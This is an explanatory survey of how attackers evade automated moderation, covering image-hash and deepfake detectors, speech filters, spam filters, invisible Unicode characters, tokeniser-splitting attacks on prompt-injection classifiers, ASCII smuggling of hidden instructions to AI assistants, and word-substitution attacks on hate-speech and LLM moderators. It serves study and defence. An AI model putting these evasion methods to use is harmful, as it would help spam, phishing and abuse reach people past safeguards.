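| Threshold | pHash variant: false matches a day | PDQ: false matches a day |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.6 for pHash, 70 bits for PDQ) | 18 million | 1 million |
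| Medium (1.1 and 85 bits) | 179 million | 130 million |
| High (1.6 and 90 bits) | 660 million | 1.6 billion |

The totals are so large partly because the system compares every picture with the whole list. If two unrelated pictures have a one in 100 million chance of matching, a picture unrelated to anything on a list of 100,000 entries has about a one in 1,000 chance of matching at least one of them. With a longer list of 500,000 entries, even PDQ's low threshold would wrongly flag 0.11% of harmless pictures, or about 5 million a day. The high threshold would still miss 23.4% of the altered pictures.

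Other simple remedies did little better. Adding the altered pictures to the list helps only if the next attack produces similar hashes, and Jain and colleagues could alter the same original to produce many different hashes. A system could wait until a user has several matches before acting, but in their simple model, people who shared 1,000 pictures, including 100 illegal ones altered to evade detection, were about as likely to reach any given number of matches as people who shared no illegal pictures.

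Keeping the scanner on the company's servers makes it harder to study but does not prevent evasion. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a report on the risks of client-side scanning, cites work by Qingying Hao and colleagues, who evaded server-side matching with a limited number of queries. The report also says that an alteration that defeats one hashing algorithm is likely to defeat many others.

### Deepfake detectors

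Deepfake detectors check pictures, videos and voice recordings for signs that software made or altered them. Some check large-scale features such as blinking or head movements. Others check the pixels for statistical traces too faint for people to see. An attacker can often remove or mask these traces without affecting how the picture looks.

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked a leading detector of synthetic images. Its training set contained 720,000 pictures, half real and half from a single image generator, yet the detector also recognised pictures from ten other generators. On unaltered pictures it had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of about 0.95, which means it had about a 95% chance of giving a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real photograph. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

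Carlini and Farid attacked a detector that separates fake images from real photographs. With full access to the detector's parameters, they reduced its AUC to 0.0005 by changing pixel values by a single brightness step. The detector then rated almost every fake as more likely to be real than almost every real photograph. They also reduced the AUC to 0.08 with a visible patch that covered 1% of the picture and could be reused on any fake. For a black-box attack, they trained their own substitute detector, which made about three times as many errors as the target. Pictures altered to fool the substitute still reduced the target's AUC to 0.22.

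The detector's AUC stayed above 0.94 under ordinary compression and blurring, but this resistance to accidental damage was a poor guide to its resistance to attack. Reducing the detector to guesswork took about a sixteenth of the distortion needed for an ImageNet classifier with the same network design.

Those numbers describe detectors and image generators from 2020. Later researchers extended the attacks to other detectors, but *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection*, a 2024 review, notes that they did not cover the more modern detection methods. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) found that leading detectors failed on high-quality synthetic speech produced by its attacks.

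An attacker can also make a genuine picture look fake, though Carlini and Farid found this harder than the reverse. To fool the detector half the time, they had to change just under 7% of the pixels in a real photograph, compared with 1% in a synthetic one. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar attack on the six vision-language models, which people now ask whether pictures are real. They altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Moon landing, so that their embeddings resembled that of the phrase "fake news", and showed each one to every model five times. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT 5.4 in 67.5%, and an image-generating version of Gemini in all of them.

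### Speech and voice messages

Speech filters usually work in two stages. A speech recogniser measures the recording's energy at each frequency over time and converts these measurements into text. A text filter then checks the text for abuse or other banned content. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, inferred from the behaviour of commercial services that most are built this way. If the recogniser produces harmless text, the text filter has nothing to flag, even if a listener would hear banned content.

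Attacks on speech recognisers are difficult to hide. *Disappeared Command* (2022) explains that sound needs much larger perturbations than images do, so methods borrowed from image research often leave audible noise. Attackers have used masking, a limitation of human hearing, to hide the noise. A loud tone at 1,000 hertz can make a quieter one at 1,100 hertz inaudible, even if a listener would hear it on its own. A loud sound also hides fainter ones just before or after it. MP3 compression uses the same effect to discard sounds that listeners would not miss.

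A model of human hearing can estimate how loud an added sound can be at each moment and frequency before people notice it. The attacker uses these estimates as the perturbation budget instead of a fixed limit, so changes can be large beneath a loud vowel or drumbeat but must be close to zero in a pause. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used a hearing model like the one in MP3 encoding to hide a chosen transcript in other recordings, and listeners rated their sound quality much higher than that of recordings altered without the model. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) made a recogniser produce full sentences chosen by the attacker in every test, with changes that listeners in a study could not hear.

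People who want to get abuse or illicit advertising past a moderator have less reason to hide the alteration, as long as listeners understand the words. Wang and colleagues studied 2,000 clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok and identified 14 kinds of edit that users make, such as raising the pitch, changing the speed, adding noise or echo, and replacing a word with one that sounds similar. They then applied these edits to harmful recordings, and human listeners confirmed that the results were still harmful.

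Some of the edited recordings got past each of the five commercial services. The highest error rates were 16.7% for Nextdata, 18.3% for AssemblyAI, 35.1% for Baidu, 38.6% for Gladia and 51.1% for Tencent. These rates are not a fair comparison of the services, because the team tested three in Chinese and two in English, with somewhat different kinds of harmful content. An academic model had an error rate of up to 45.7%, which fell almost to zero after the team retrained it on edited recordings. That result covers the kinds of edit used in the retraining, and users may invent others.

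### Compression, cropping and loudspeakers

An attacker often calculates a perturbation for one exact set of numbers, but those numbers may change before they reach the filter. Saving a picture can erase a change as small as the panda perturbation, because it rounds brightness to whole steps. Carlini and Farid first attacked the deepfake detector with changes so small that they vanished even in a PNG file, a format that otherwise preserves every pixel. They then limited the attack to changes of one whole step, and the altered pictures could fool the detector even after JPEG compression.

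JPEG compression removes more because it rounds off fine detail that people hardly notice, which may include much of a faint perturbation. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels. If a perturbation raises one pixel by two steps and lowers the next by two, averaging the pair cancels both changes. Cropping and rotation move the pattern to different positions in the network's input, where it may no longer work. MP3 compression may similarly remove perturbations from sound, since it discards the masked parts of a recording, where a masking attack hides its changes.

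Playing a recording through a loudspeaker alters it further. The loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, the room adds background noise, and every wall returns an echo. An echo from a wall about 3.4 metres away arrives roughly 20 milliseconds late. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech, that is a delay of 320 measurements. A perturbation that depends on precise timing is unlikely to survive. The 2019 attack that worked in every direct test also worked in simulated rooms, but not when the recordings were played through the air.

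Attackers can prepare for these changes by simulating them. Instead of raising the model's loss L for one version of the input, they look for a perturbation δ that raises the average

average over T of L(T(x + δ))

where each T here is a possible change, such as a different crop, compression setting or room. The perturbation usually has to be larger to work across all of them. *Imperio* (2019) used simulated room echoes to make recordings that fooled a speech recogniser in several real rooms, even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. Simulated echoes worked better than echoes measured in real rooms, so the attacker did not need to know the room in advance. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, combined the two aims by applying the hearing model and the simulated echoes from the start of the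 calculation.

A platform that compresses every upload will remove some of the most delicate perturbations, but not a sticker, a heavy blur or a change of pitch. Compression may also fail against a faint perturbation designed to withstand it. Zhang and colleagues applied random changes to their pictures while calculating the perturbations, and the resulting pictures fooled commercial systems whose internal processing they did not know.

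## How does text get past spam filters?

Attackers cannot spread a faint disturbance over a whole message as they can over a picture. A pixel can become one step brighter without anyone noticing, but changing even one letter can produce a different word, as when "cash" becomes "cast". Researchers also find it harder to set a fair perturbation budget for text. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that they must restrict the kinds of edit allowed as well as how far the result may differ from the original.

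Spammers exploit the difference between what a person sees on the screen and the stored characters that the filter processes. A person can ignore a few stray words at the bottom of a message and cannot see an invisible character, but either may change how the filter classifies the message.

### Adding innocent words

Many early learned filters used a method called naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight according to how often it appears in each kind of mail:

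weight = ln(share of spam containing the word ÷ share of legitimate mail containing it)

A word that appears in 3% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail has a weight of ln 0.6, or about −0.5, where ln is the natural logarithm. As in the three-word filter, the score is the sum of the weights, plus a constant that reflects how common spam is overall. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as evidence independent of the words around it.

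Suppose a loan advertisement scores +4.0, which corresponds to estimated odds of about 55 to 1 that it is spam, and the filter blocks anything that scores 0 or more. The spammer then adds innocent words that each lower the score by 0.5. Eight of them bring it to exactly 0, which is still blocked, but a ninth brings it to −0.5 and the message gets through. The recipient sees the same offer with nine out-of-place words below it.

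Paul Graham, who did much to popularise word-based spam filters, wrote in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that spammers can get past one only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. He doubted that they could manage the first, because the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and the terms they use at work, which differ from one recipient to the next.

Experiments in 2004 partly supported his view. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks he tried on POPFile, a filter he had written. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 messages with random words to a single user. Each contained a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. He used the alerts to train a second filter, which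 identified a small set of words that could get a message past the first.

The successful words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". In the online discussion *spam classification breaker*, one participant guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott hotel. The participant's own filter would not have treated the same words as signs of legitimate mail. The attack took thousands of messages to reach one person, and a mail program that did not load remote images would have prevented it.

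#### One filter for many people

A list of innocent words is worth more to a spammer if the same filter protects many users. It is also easier to compile if the spammer knows the filter's weights. Dalvi and colleagues gave their simulated attacker this knowledge and let it add up to 20 words to each of 481 spam messages. A naive Bayes filter had missed 94 of the originals, but it missed all 481 of the altered messages. (An attacker who could only replace words with synonyms got 408 through.)

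Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipated the attack. For each incoming message, it estimated how likely the attacker was to have produced it by altering a more obvious spam message. This filter missed only 93 of the 481 padded messages and flagged none of the 2,412 legitimate ones. However, it had to predict the attacker's behaviour correctly. When they let both sides adapt over several rounds, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. The innocent words the attacker favoured became signs of spam, so the attacker stopped using them, and the next version of the filter treated them as innocent again.

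Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how well attackers could do without knowing a filter's weights. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum-entropy filter also adds up weights, but chooses them specifically to separate spam from legitimate mail. They then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

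When attackers had no feedback from the filter, their success depended heavily on which words they added. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already using so many of them. Common English words helped, but an attacker needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the list and the filter. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best lists of these, an attacker needed only 112 words for one filter and 149 for the other.

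An attacker who could send test messages needed to add far fewer words. Lowd and Meek started from a message that the filter only just classified as spam, so that adding one innocent word would change the verdict. They could then test dictionary words one at a time. A slower version of the attack also ranked the words by how much they helped a message get past the filter.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: test messages |
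|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First innocent words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best innocent words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but adding nine well-chosen words was enough to defeat it. It gave some words very large weights. The word weighted most strongly towards legitimate mail supplied 63% of the drop in score needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

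Finding the best list is more worthwhile when the filter protects more people. Lowd and Meek thought it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million messages through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Frequent retraining was the only defence found to be effective. Under the best-words attack, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99.9% less. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much of the attacked spam as they had blocked of the original spam. The test did not let the attacker find new words after the retraining, so it shows that a filter can recover from a known list of words, but not that it can stay ahead of an attacker who keeps finding new ones.

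Retraining may also cause a filter to flag more legitimate mail, because ordinary people use the added words too. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 study by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who trained a filter on spam padded with common English words. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Tests based only on a message's words may exaggerate the danger. In another 2004 study, Wittel and Wu got spam past the filter SpamBayes by adding 50 common words. Graham-Cumming notes that critics objected to the test messages, which had very little header information (the technical record of a message's sender and route). Most filters of this kind use headers extensively, and adding words to a message does not change its headers.

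### Disguising the incriminating words

The other way past the filter is to disguise the bad words so that only people can read them. Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, a report on an early spam conference, gives "V1agra" and "V i a g r a" as examples. A naive Bayes filter that was not trained on "V1agra" may give it a weight of zero. If "Viagra" contributed +3.0 to a message's score of +4.0, the misspelling lowers the score to +1.0, and three innocent words are then enough to get the message past the filter. But the disguise soon stops working. Legitimate mail hardly ever contains "V1agra", so a filter retrained on a few examples may treat it as stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

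Spammers also used the layout of the message to hide words from filters. Slides by Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, show words assembled from fragments in the cells of a borderless table. A reader saw complete words, but the filter received the fragments with formatting code between them. By about 2007, many spammers were putting the whole advertisement into a picture, which left the filter almost no text to analyse. When filter makers added text recognition, spammers blurred the letters or scattered specks over them so that people could still read the words but the software could not.

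Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, offers less conspicuous disguises. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied four of them:

- Look-alike letters: the Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most fonts but has a different number.
- Invisible characters: a zero-width space, for example, takes up no room on the screen.
- Direction characters: these allow Hebrew or Arabic to appear within English text, but they can also make letters appear in a different order from the one in which they are stored.
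- Deletion characters: a backspace can remove a letter from the display while leaving it in the stored text.

Three such characters were enough to break most of the language models that Boucher and colleagues tested. The attacks also worked on commercial systems, including some from Microsoft and Google, and required no knowledge of how the model worked. The study looked at language software in general, but phishers had already used invisible characters in email. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), in late 2018 the security team Avanan found attackers putting zero-width characters inside malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's Office 365 protection.

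### How a tokeniser splits a word

A filter based on a modern language model normally first uses a program called a tokeniser to divide the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, and the model has learned its meaning from many examples. An unexpected character can break the word into less familiar pieces. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which used the characters from *Bad Characters* to attack a fact-checking system, explains that the tokeniser either replaces the affected text with a general "unknown" token or divides it into the wrong parts.

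Adding ordinary letters to words can also get text past a filter. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) did this while keeping the text understandable to people, and tested it on classifiers for spam, toxic language and prompt injection (text that tries to give a language model unauthorised instructions). The attack worked on models that used BPE or WordPiece, two common kinds of tokeniser, but not on models that used a third kind, Unigram.

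The three tokenisers split text differently. WordPiece works from left to right and takes the longest piece in its vocabulary at each point. If someone puts an "f" before "instructions", WordPiece may split the result into "fin", "struct" and "ions", so "instructions" never appears as a piece. BPE (byte pair encoding) starts with small units and joins neighbouring pairs in a fixed order learned from its training text. It may join the extra letter to the start of the word before it has joined the rest.

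Unigram gives each possible piece of a string a probability, multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in each possible division, and chooses the division with the highest result. Suppose the string is "finstructions". If "f" has a probability of 0.001 and "instructions" 0.0001, the result is one in 10 million. If "fin", "struct" and "ions" have probabilities of 0.0005, 0.0002 and 0.001, the result is one in 10 billion. Unigram therefore chooses "f" and "instructions", and the classifier still receives the word it was trained to recognise. Security Boulevard's *Novel TokenBreak Attack Method Can Bypass LLM Security Features* (2025) reports that the Unigram tokeniser kept "instructions" as a token in the researchers' example, whereas the other two tokenisers broke it up.

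The Hacker News' *New TokenBreak Attack Bypasses AI* (2025) reports that the researchers recommended using Unigram models where possible and training on examples of the attack. But the choice of tokeniser gives no general protection. Unigram can still find the original word after an extra letter is added at the front, but an invisible character in the middle splits the word.

Misspelling a few words may not be enough to get spam past a filter. The text-message filter that Hummel and colleagues tested still recognised spam addressed to a "netw0rk cust0mer".

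### The "funding" campaign of 2026

On 3 September 2026, Microsoft described a phishing campaign that used invisible characters on a very large scale. The characters came from Unicode's Tags block, which contains invisible copies of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. The block, now largely obsolete, was created to label the language of a text. It became well known in 2025 because attackers could use it to hide instructions to AI assistants, a technique called ASCII smuggling.

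Microsoft's researchers looked for such instructions in email using a detection rule, or signature, that flagged any message containing a tag character. The first version also flagged harmless messages that contained the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales. Unicode encodes each of these emojis as a black flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell a code for the country, such as "gbwls" for Wales. After the researchers excluded these flags, most remaining hits came from email-security systems, mailbox providers and people testing or forwarding examples.

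The signature matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The researchers examined a sample and found no hidden instructions. The messages offered business loans and credit lines, and the sender had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding". A recipient saw the normal word, but a filter searching for the exact word would not find it. A tokeniser might split the word into "fun", an unfamiliar character and "ding".

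The daily count of messages containing tag characters peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. The sender sent almost all of them on weekdays. Weekday volume had fallen by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply again after 15 May, although some messages arrived until at least mid-June. The wider campaign, which the security company Fortra had described earlier, continued after the sender had largely abandoned tag characters. Microsoft does not say why the sender stopped using them.

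Besides using invisible characters, the senders disguised their messages by sending them from hundreds of disposable domains, whose names recombined words such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian", and through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service. Many of the links led first to ActiveCampaign's own tracking addresses. A filter that relied on the sender's reputation therefore had to separate the campaign from ordinary newsletters sent through the same service. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system classified a message the same way with or without the invisible characters, and that it treated heavy use of them as suspicious.

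Microsoft says its protection flagged over 99% of the messages through layers that did not depend on detecting the tag characters, including sender and link reputation, impersonation checks, and spam and phishing classifiers. This figure is Microsoft's assessment of its own product. Microsoft gives no results for the same messages without the hidden characters, so the figure does not show how much the trick weakened the text classifier. If the other layers missed 1% on the busiest day, they would have missed about 23,700 messages.

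### Converting text to a standard form

The usual defence against hidden characters is normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before the filter classifies it. Normalisation removes invisible characters and may replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones. If a hidden character split "funding" in two, removing it rejoins the halves, so both a word list and a tokeniser can recognise the word. A filter that looks for suspicious words before normalising the text will still miss the disguised ones.

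The program also needs a list of which characters to remove. Spammers had used zero-width spaces for years, so many filters already looked for them, but Microsoft warns that some may not handle the less familiar tag characters in the same way. Another method does not need a complete list. It turns the message into a picture and uses text recognition to extract what a person would see. Microsoft's filter can do this to help expose hidden characters, using the same technology that spammers tried to defeat with blurred pictures.

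Removing or replacing every unusual character would damage some legitimate text. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters apart, and converting every Cyrillic "а" to a Latin one would spoil a message in Russian. A filter can instead normalise a copy of each message and leave the original unchanged. It can also look for suspicious combinations, such as a single Cyrillic letter inside an otherwise Latin word.

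Normalisation can also destroy useful evidence unless the filter records which characters it removes. Tag characters are a strong warning sign because they are so rare in ordinary mail. Suppose that, apart from the three flags, they appear in one in 1,000 spam messages and one in a million legitimate ones. A naive Bayes filter would give them a weight of ln 1,000, or about +6.9. The loan advertisement that scored +4.0 would now score +10.9, and the spammer would need 22 innocent words instead of nine to get it through. Without the exception for flags, a legitimate newsletter containing the Welsh flag could receive the same penalty.

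## How does text get past moderation of abuse and hate speech?

Much of the evidence that a message is spam lies outside its wording, such as the sender's reputation or where a link leads. Whether a comment is abusive depends mainly on its meaning, which can change with context. "You people never learn" may be a joke between friends or an insult aimed at a whole community. As with spam, a disguised abusive message must still make sense to its readers, though they will tolerate odd spelling and bad grammar.

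People also disagree about what counts as abuse, so models trained on two carefully labelled datasets may learn different rules. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, measured the effect using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses hateful comments or flags harmless ones. A model trained to recognise personal attacks on Wikipedia scored 0.86 on Wikipedia comments, but only 0.24 to 0.50 on three collections of tweets labelled for hate speech, racism or sexism. Several model designs performed about equally well when the team retrained them on the same collection, which suggests that the examples and labels mattered more than the design.

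### Misspellings and friendly words

Perspective, a service that Google and its offshoot Jigsaw launched in 2017, gives each comment a "toxicity" score. Its developers trained it on millions of comments rated by panels of ten people. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues attacked it through a public website that showed the score for any phrase (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). They took nine rude phrases from the site's samples and altered the offending words by hand, doubling or swapping letters or inserting dots and spaces, until the score dropped. "It's stupid and wrong" fell from 89% to 17% when they misspelled "stupid" as "stuipd". Across the nine phrases, scores of 79–91% fell to 2–20%.

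An alteration that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of useful misspellings. Random misspellings were less reliable. The test was very small, and Google soon improved the service. When Gröndahl and colleagues tried the same nine alterations in 2018, the phrases scored between 38% and 94%.

Gröndahl and colleagues then ran automatic attacks on seven hate-speech models. Five were word-based, meaning they looked up each word in a fixed vocabulary. The other two used short runs of characters. The table gives F1 scores for hateful comments only.

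| Change to the hateful comments | Two character-based models | Five word-based models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 |
| Swapping two letters within words | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 |
| Replacing letters with digits | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 |
| Adding 10–50 common English words | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 |
| Removing all spaces | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 |

Removing the spaces turns "your ideas are worthless" into "yourideasareworthless", which a word-based model treats as one unknown word. A character-based model still finds most of the letter sequences it has learned. Adding friendly words lowers the abuse score, as it does with spam, but a threat that ends with a compliment is still a threat.

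The team's last attack removed every space and added the word "love". It reduced the scores of all the word-based models to 0.01 or less and those of the character-based ones to 0.52 and 0.55. It also lowered Perspective's toxicity scores for Hosseini and colleagues' nine phrases from 88–99% to 15–37%. Perspective called comments scoring below 40% unlikely to be toxic.

Retraining on altered comments recovered most of the performance lost to added words. It didn't help word-based models when the spaces were missing, because they read each run-together comment as a single unknown word. Normalising the text by removing the spaces from every comment, in both training and use, remedied this for character-based models and lowered their scores by at most 0.03.

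### Searching for substitute words

A spell-checker can repair "stuipd", but it has nothing to correct if the attacker replaces "stupid" with "unwise". Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, automated the search for such substitutes in a program called TextFooler. It is a query attack that needs only the target's scores. It first measures how much each word contributes to the verdict:

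importance of a word = score of the whole text − score of the text without that word

Suppose a filter gives "That was a foolish idea" a hostility score of 0.90. Without "foolish" the score is 0.25, so that word has an importance of 0.65. Without "idea" it is 0.86, an importance of only 0.04. The program then works as follows:

1. Start with the most important word and list up to 50 words with similar meanings, using embeddings in which near-synonyms lie close together.
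2. Keep only those that are the same part of speech.
3. Put each one into the sentence and discard it if a separate model judges that the sentence's meaning has changed too much.
4. If any remaining word changes the verdict, choose the one that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise keep the word that lowers the score most and move on to the next most important word.

Jin and colleagues tested the program on film reviews, news and other texts rather than abuse. It reduced the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews. On average, it changed 16.7% of the words in a review and queried the model 166 times. When the program chose the words to replace at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop depended on how it ranked the words.

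### Whether the message survives

The third step uses a model to check whether the meaning has changed, and that model may be wrong. Jin and colleagues had people check 100 altered film reviews. Readers gave the altered and original versions the same label 92% of the time and rated most pairs as similar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. They asked judges directly whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, below the 4 that meant "agree". In one review, it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Half of its outputs also had more grammatical errors than the originals.

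Morris and colleagues then raised the program's similarity thresholds to match the human judgements and added a grammar checker. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of the original successes depended on changes that careful readers would reject.

Changing a classifier's verdict without changing a text's meaning is difficult partly because the words that decide the verdict often carry the opinion, so replacing them may change both. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people, rather than a program, chose the substitute words. Independent readers found that only 58% of the texts that changed the classifier's verdict kept their original sentiment. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports success rates above 90% for a program that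 made at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than the earlier TextFooler, but also reports that some of its substitutes are not synonyms.

These results matter less for abuse than they first appear to. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) distinguishes validity, where readers would still give the altered text its original label, from naturalness, where the text does not look tampered with. An abuser needs the text to be valid, but often does not need it to look natural.

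In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether hate speech altered to evade detectors kept its meaning. They took 120 hateful messages written by language models and attacked three detectors that had flagged them all: Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service and the openly available TweetHate model. TextFooler got about 97% of the messages past each detector, but some no longer attacked the same group because the program had replaced the group's name. The team therefore ran it again with those names protected. They also had a small language model, BLOOMZ-3B, paraphrase whole messages, and three people checked a sample of the results.

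| Detector | Word substitution: got past | Word substitution: still as hateful | Paraphrase: got past | Paraphrase: still as hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 85.2% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 34.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 95.5% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 44.4% |
| TweetHate | 95.2% | 100% | 83.3% | 39.1% |

Multiplying the two rates gives a rough measure of useful success, which is 81–95% for word substitution but only 29–42% for paraphrase. The checks covered 30 original messages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the methods is too large to be due to chance.

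Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and also found that paraphrases often lost the hatred or its target. They suspect that BLOOMZ-3B's safety training softened the messages. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, wrote no hate speech in 1,836 responses each, but the openly available Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote it in 1,253. An attacker can choose the less cautious model, so paraphrasing may come to succeed more often than it did in these tests.

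Word substitution took more than 200 queries per message, which could exceed a platform's posting limits. Shen and colleagues avoided these repeated queries with a transfer attack. They trained each substitute model on the detector's outputs for about 5,800 texts, then submitted each altered message to the real detector only once. Between 33% and 50% of the altered messages got past it.

### Coded vocabulary

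Communities also evade filters without software, by agreeing on new words. Abusers can replace a banned word with another that sounds the same, as if an English speaker wrote "brake" for "break". *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) cites research on political activists in China who also used homophones, to get censored terms past keyword filters on Weibo.

A community can also give an ordinary word a private meaning. Suppose the members of a forum start calling supporters of a rival football club "umbrellas". If a filter was trained on older posts, where the word appears only in harmless comments about the weather, it would classify "someone should break every umbrella in town" as harmless too. Moderators have to notice the new meaning, collect and label enough examples, then retrain and test the filter. By then the community may have switched to another word.

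Retraining also works less well against a coded word such as "umbrella" than against a disguised spelling such as "V1agra", because people still use "umbrella" in its ordinary sense. If 200 of the 10,000 posts containing "umbrella" use the coded meaning, a filter that blocks the word will remove 49 harmless posts for every abusive one. To avoid this, the filter has to learn which surrounding words signal the insult, and that takes more examples.

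### Current moderation models

OpenAI has since replaced the Moderation model that Shen and colleagues attacked. When Becker and colleagues tested its successor, omni-Moderation, on the same 120 messages, word substitution with protected group names succeeded 13 percentage points less often. Simple misspellings still worked for 71.1% of the messages, down from 72.8%. The success rate on the original sample was slightly inflated because six of its messages fell below the detector's threshold before anyone altered them. On a fresh sample the rate was 66.7%. In a very small check by hand, 80% of the messages that evaded detection through misspelling were as hateful as the originals, so the weakness that Hosseini and colleagues demonstrated in 2017 remains.

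Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found marked shortcomings in Perspective after a major update to its model. The service will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so it will not provide a longer comparison.

Some platforms now ask general language models to judge posts. These models can take more context into account, though *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) notes that their verdicts remain sensitive to borderline and ambiguous cases. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on Chinese text. It started from 5,002 real posts that had escaped moderation until users reported them, many disguised with homophones, split characters or coded expressions. A language model rewrote groups of similar posts over 12 rounds, using the moderator's verdicts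 to improve its approach. A rewrite counted as a success only if the moderator passed it and a separate check found the harm still recognisable.

The attack succeeded 80.3% of the time on average against seven leading models. Abuse was harder to disguise than pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, or advertising. Its average success rate was 62.5%, ranging from 46.8% against GPT-5.5 to 78.6% against GLM 5.1. Smaller models were easier to fool, and extra training on real moderation data barely helped. It reduced the attack's overall success rate against one small model from 92.2% to 89.1%, but made two others slightly easier to fool.

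A language model also checked whether the rewrites were still recognisably harmful. In a sample, people agreed with 83.8% of its decisions that a rewrite was still harmful, and most of its errors were harmful rewrites it judged harmless, so the success rates are probably not inflated. But the test started from posts that had already beaten a filter, and it did not measure false alarms, so a moderator that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

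Evidence for other languages is more limited. Becker and colleagues cite SEAHateCheck, a 2026 set of tests for Southeast Asian languages with little training data, which exposed persistent failures on slang and implied hatred.

### Harmless speech that filters remove

Lowering the threshold to catch more disguised abuse can also block harmless comments, which can score higher than the abuse. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to their nine phrases, the negated versions scored between 65% and 84%, with "It's not stupid and wrong" at 83%. The misspelled insults had scored no more than 20%, so any threshold low enough to block them would also have blocked every negated phrase.

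Swearing causes similar errors. In 2018, adding a swear word to "I love you" raised its Perspective score from 2% to 77%. Gröndahl and colleagues also tested five models on tweets that people had labelled offensive but not hateful. Four of the models flagged 60–77% of these tweets as hateful. The fifth flagged only 11%, but mainly because it did not recognise many of the words.

Filters can also learn to treat the names of groups as signs of abuse. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most comments in Perspective's training data that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic. The labels were mostly correct, but the model learned to associate the names with abuse. In 2026, Becker and colleagues saw a similar pattern in texts about gay people. With the thresholds they had chosen, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, and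 most detectors wrongly flagged comments such as "Gay people are awesome". The problem was absent from the original study's results, so they blame their thresholds. A threshold that gives the best overall score can therefore fail badly for one group.

The same bias can enter through the labels when the people who label the training comments do not know a dialect. They may mark its everyday expressions as rude, and the filter will then remove its speakers' posts more often than other people's. The filter may also block victims who quote an insult to report it, because their posts contain the words it has learned to block. Ignoring text in quotation marks would prevent this, but abusers could then put their insults in quotation marks.

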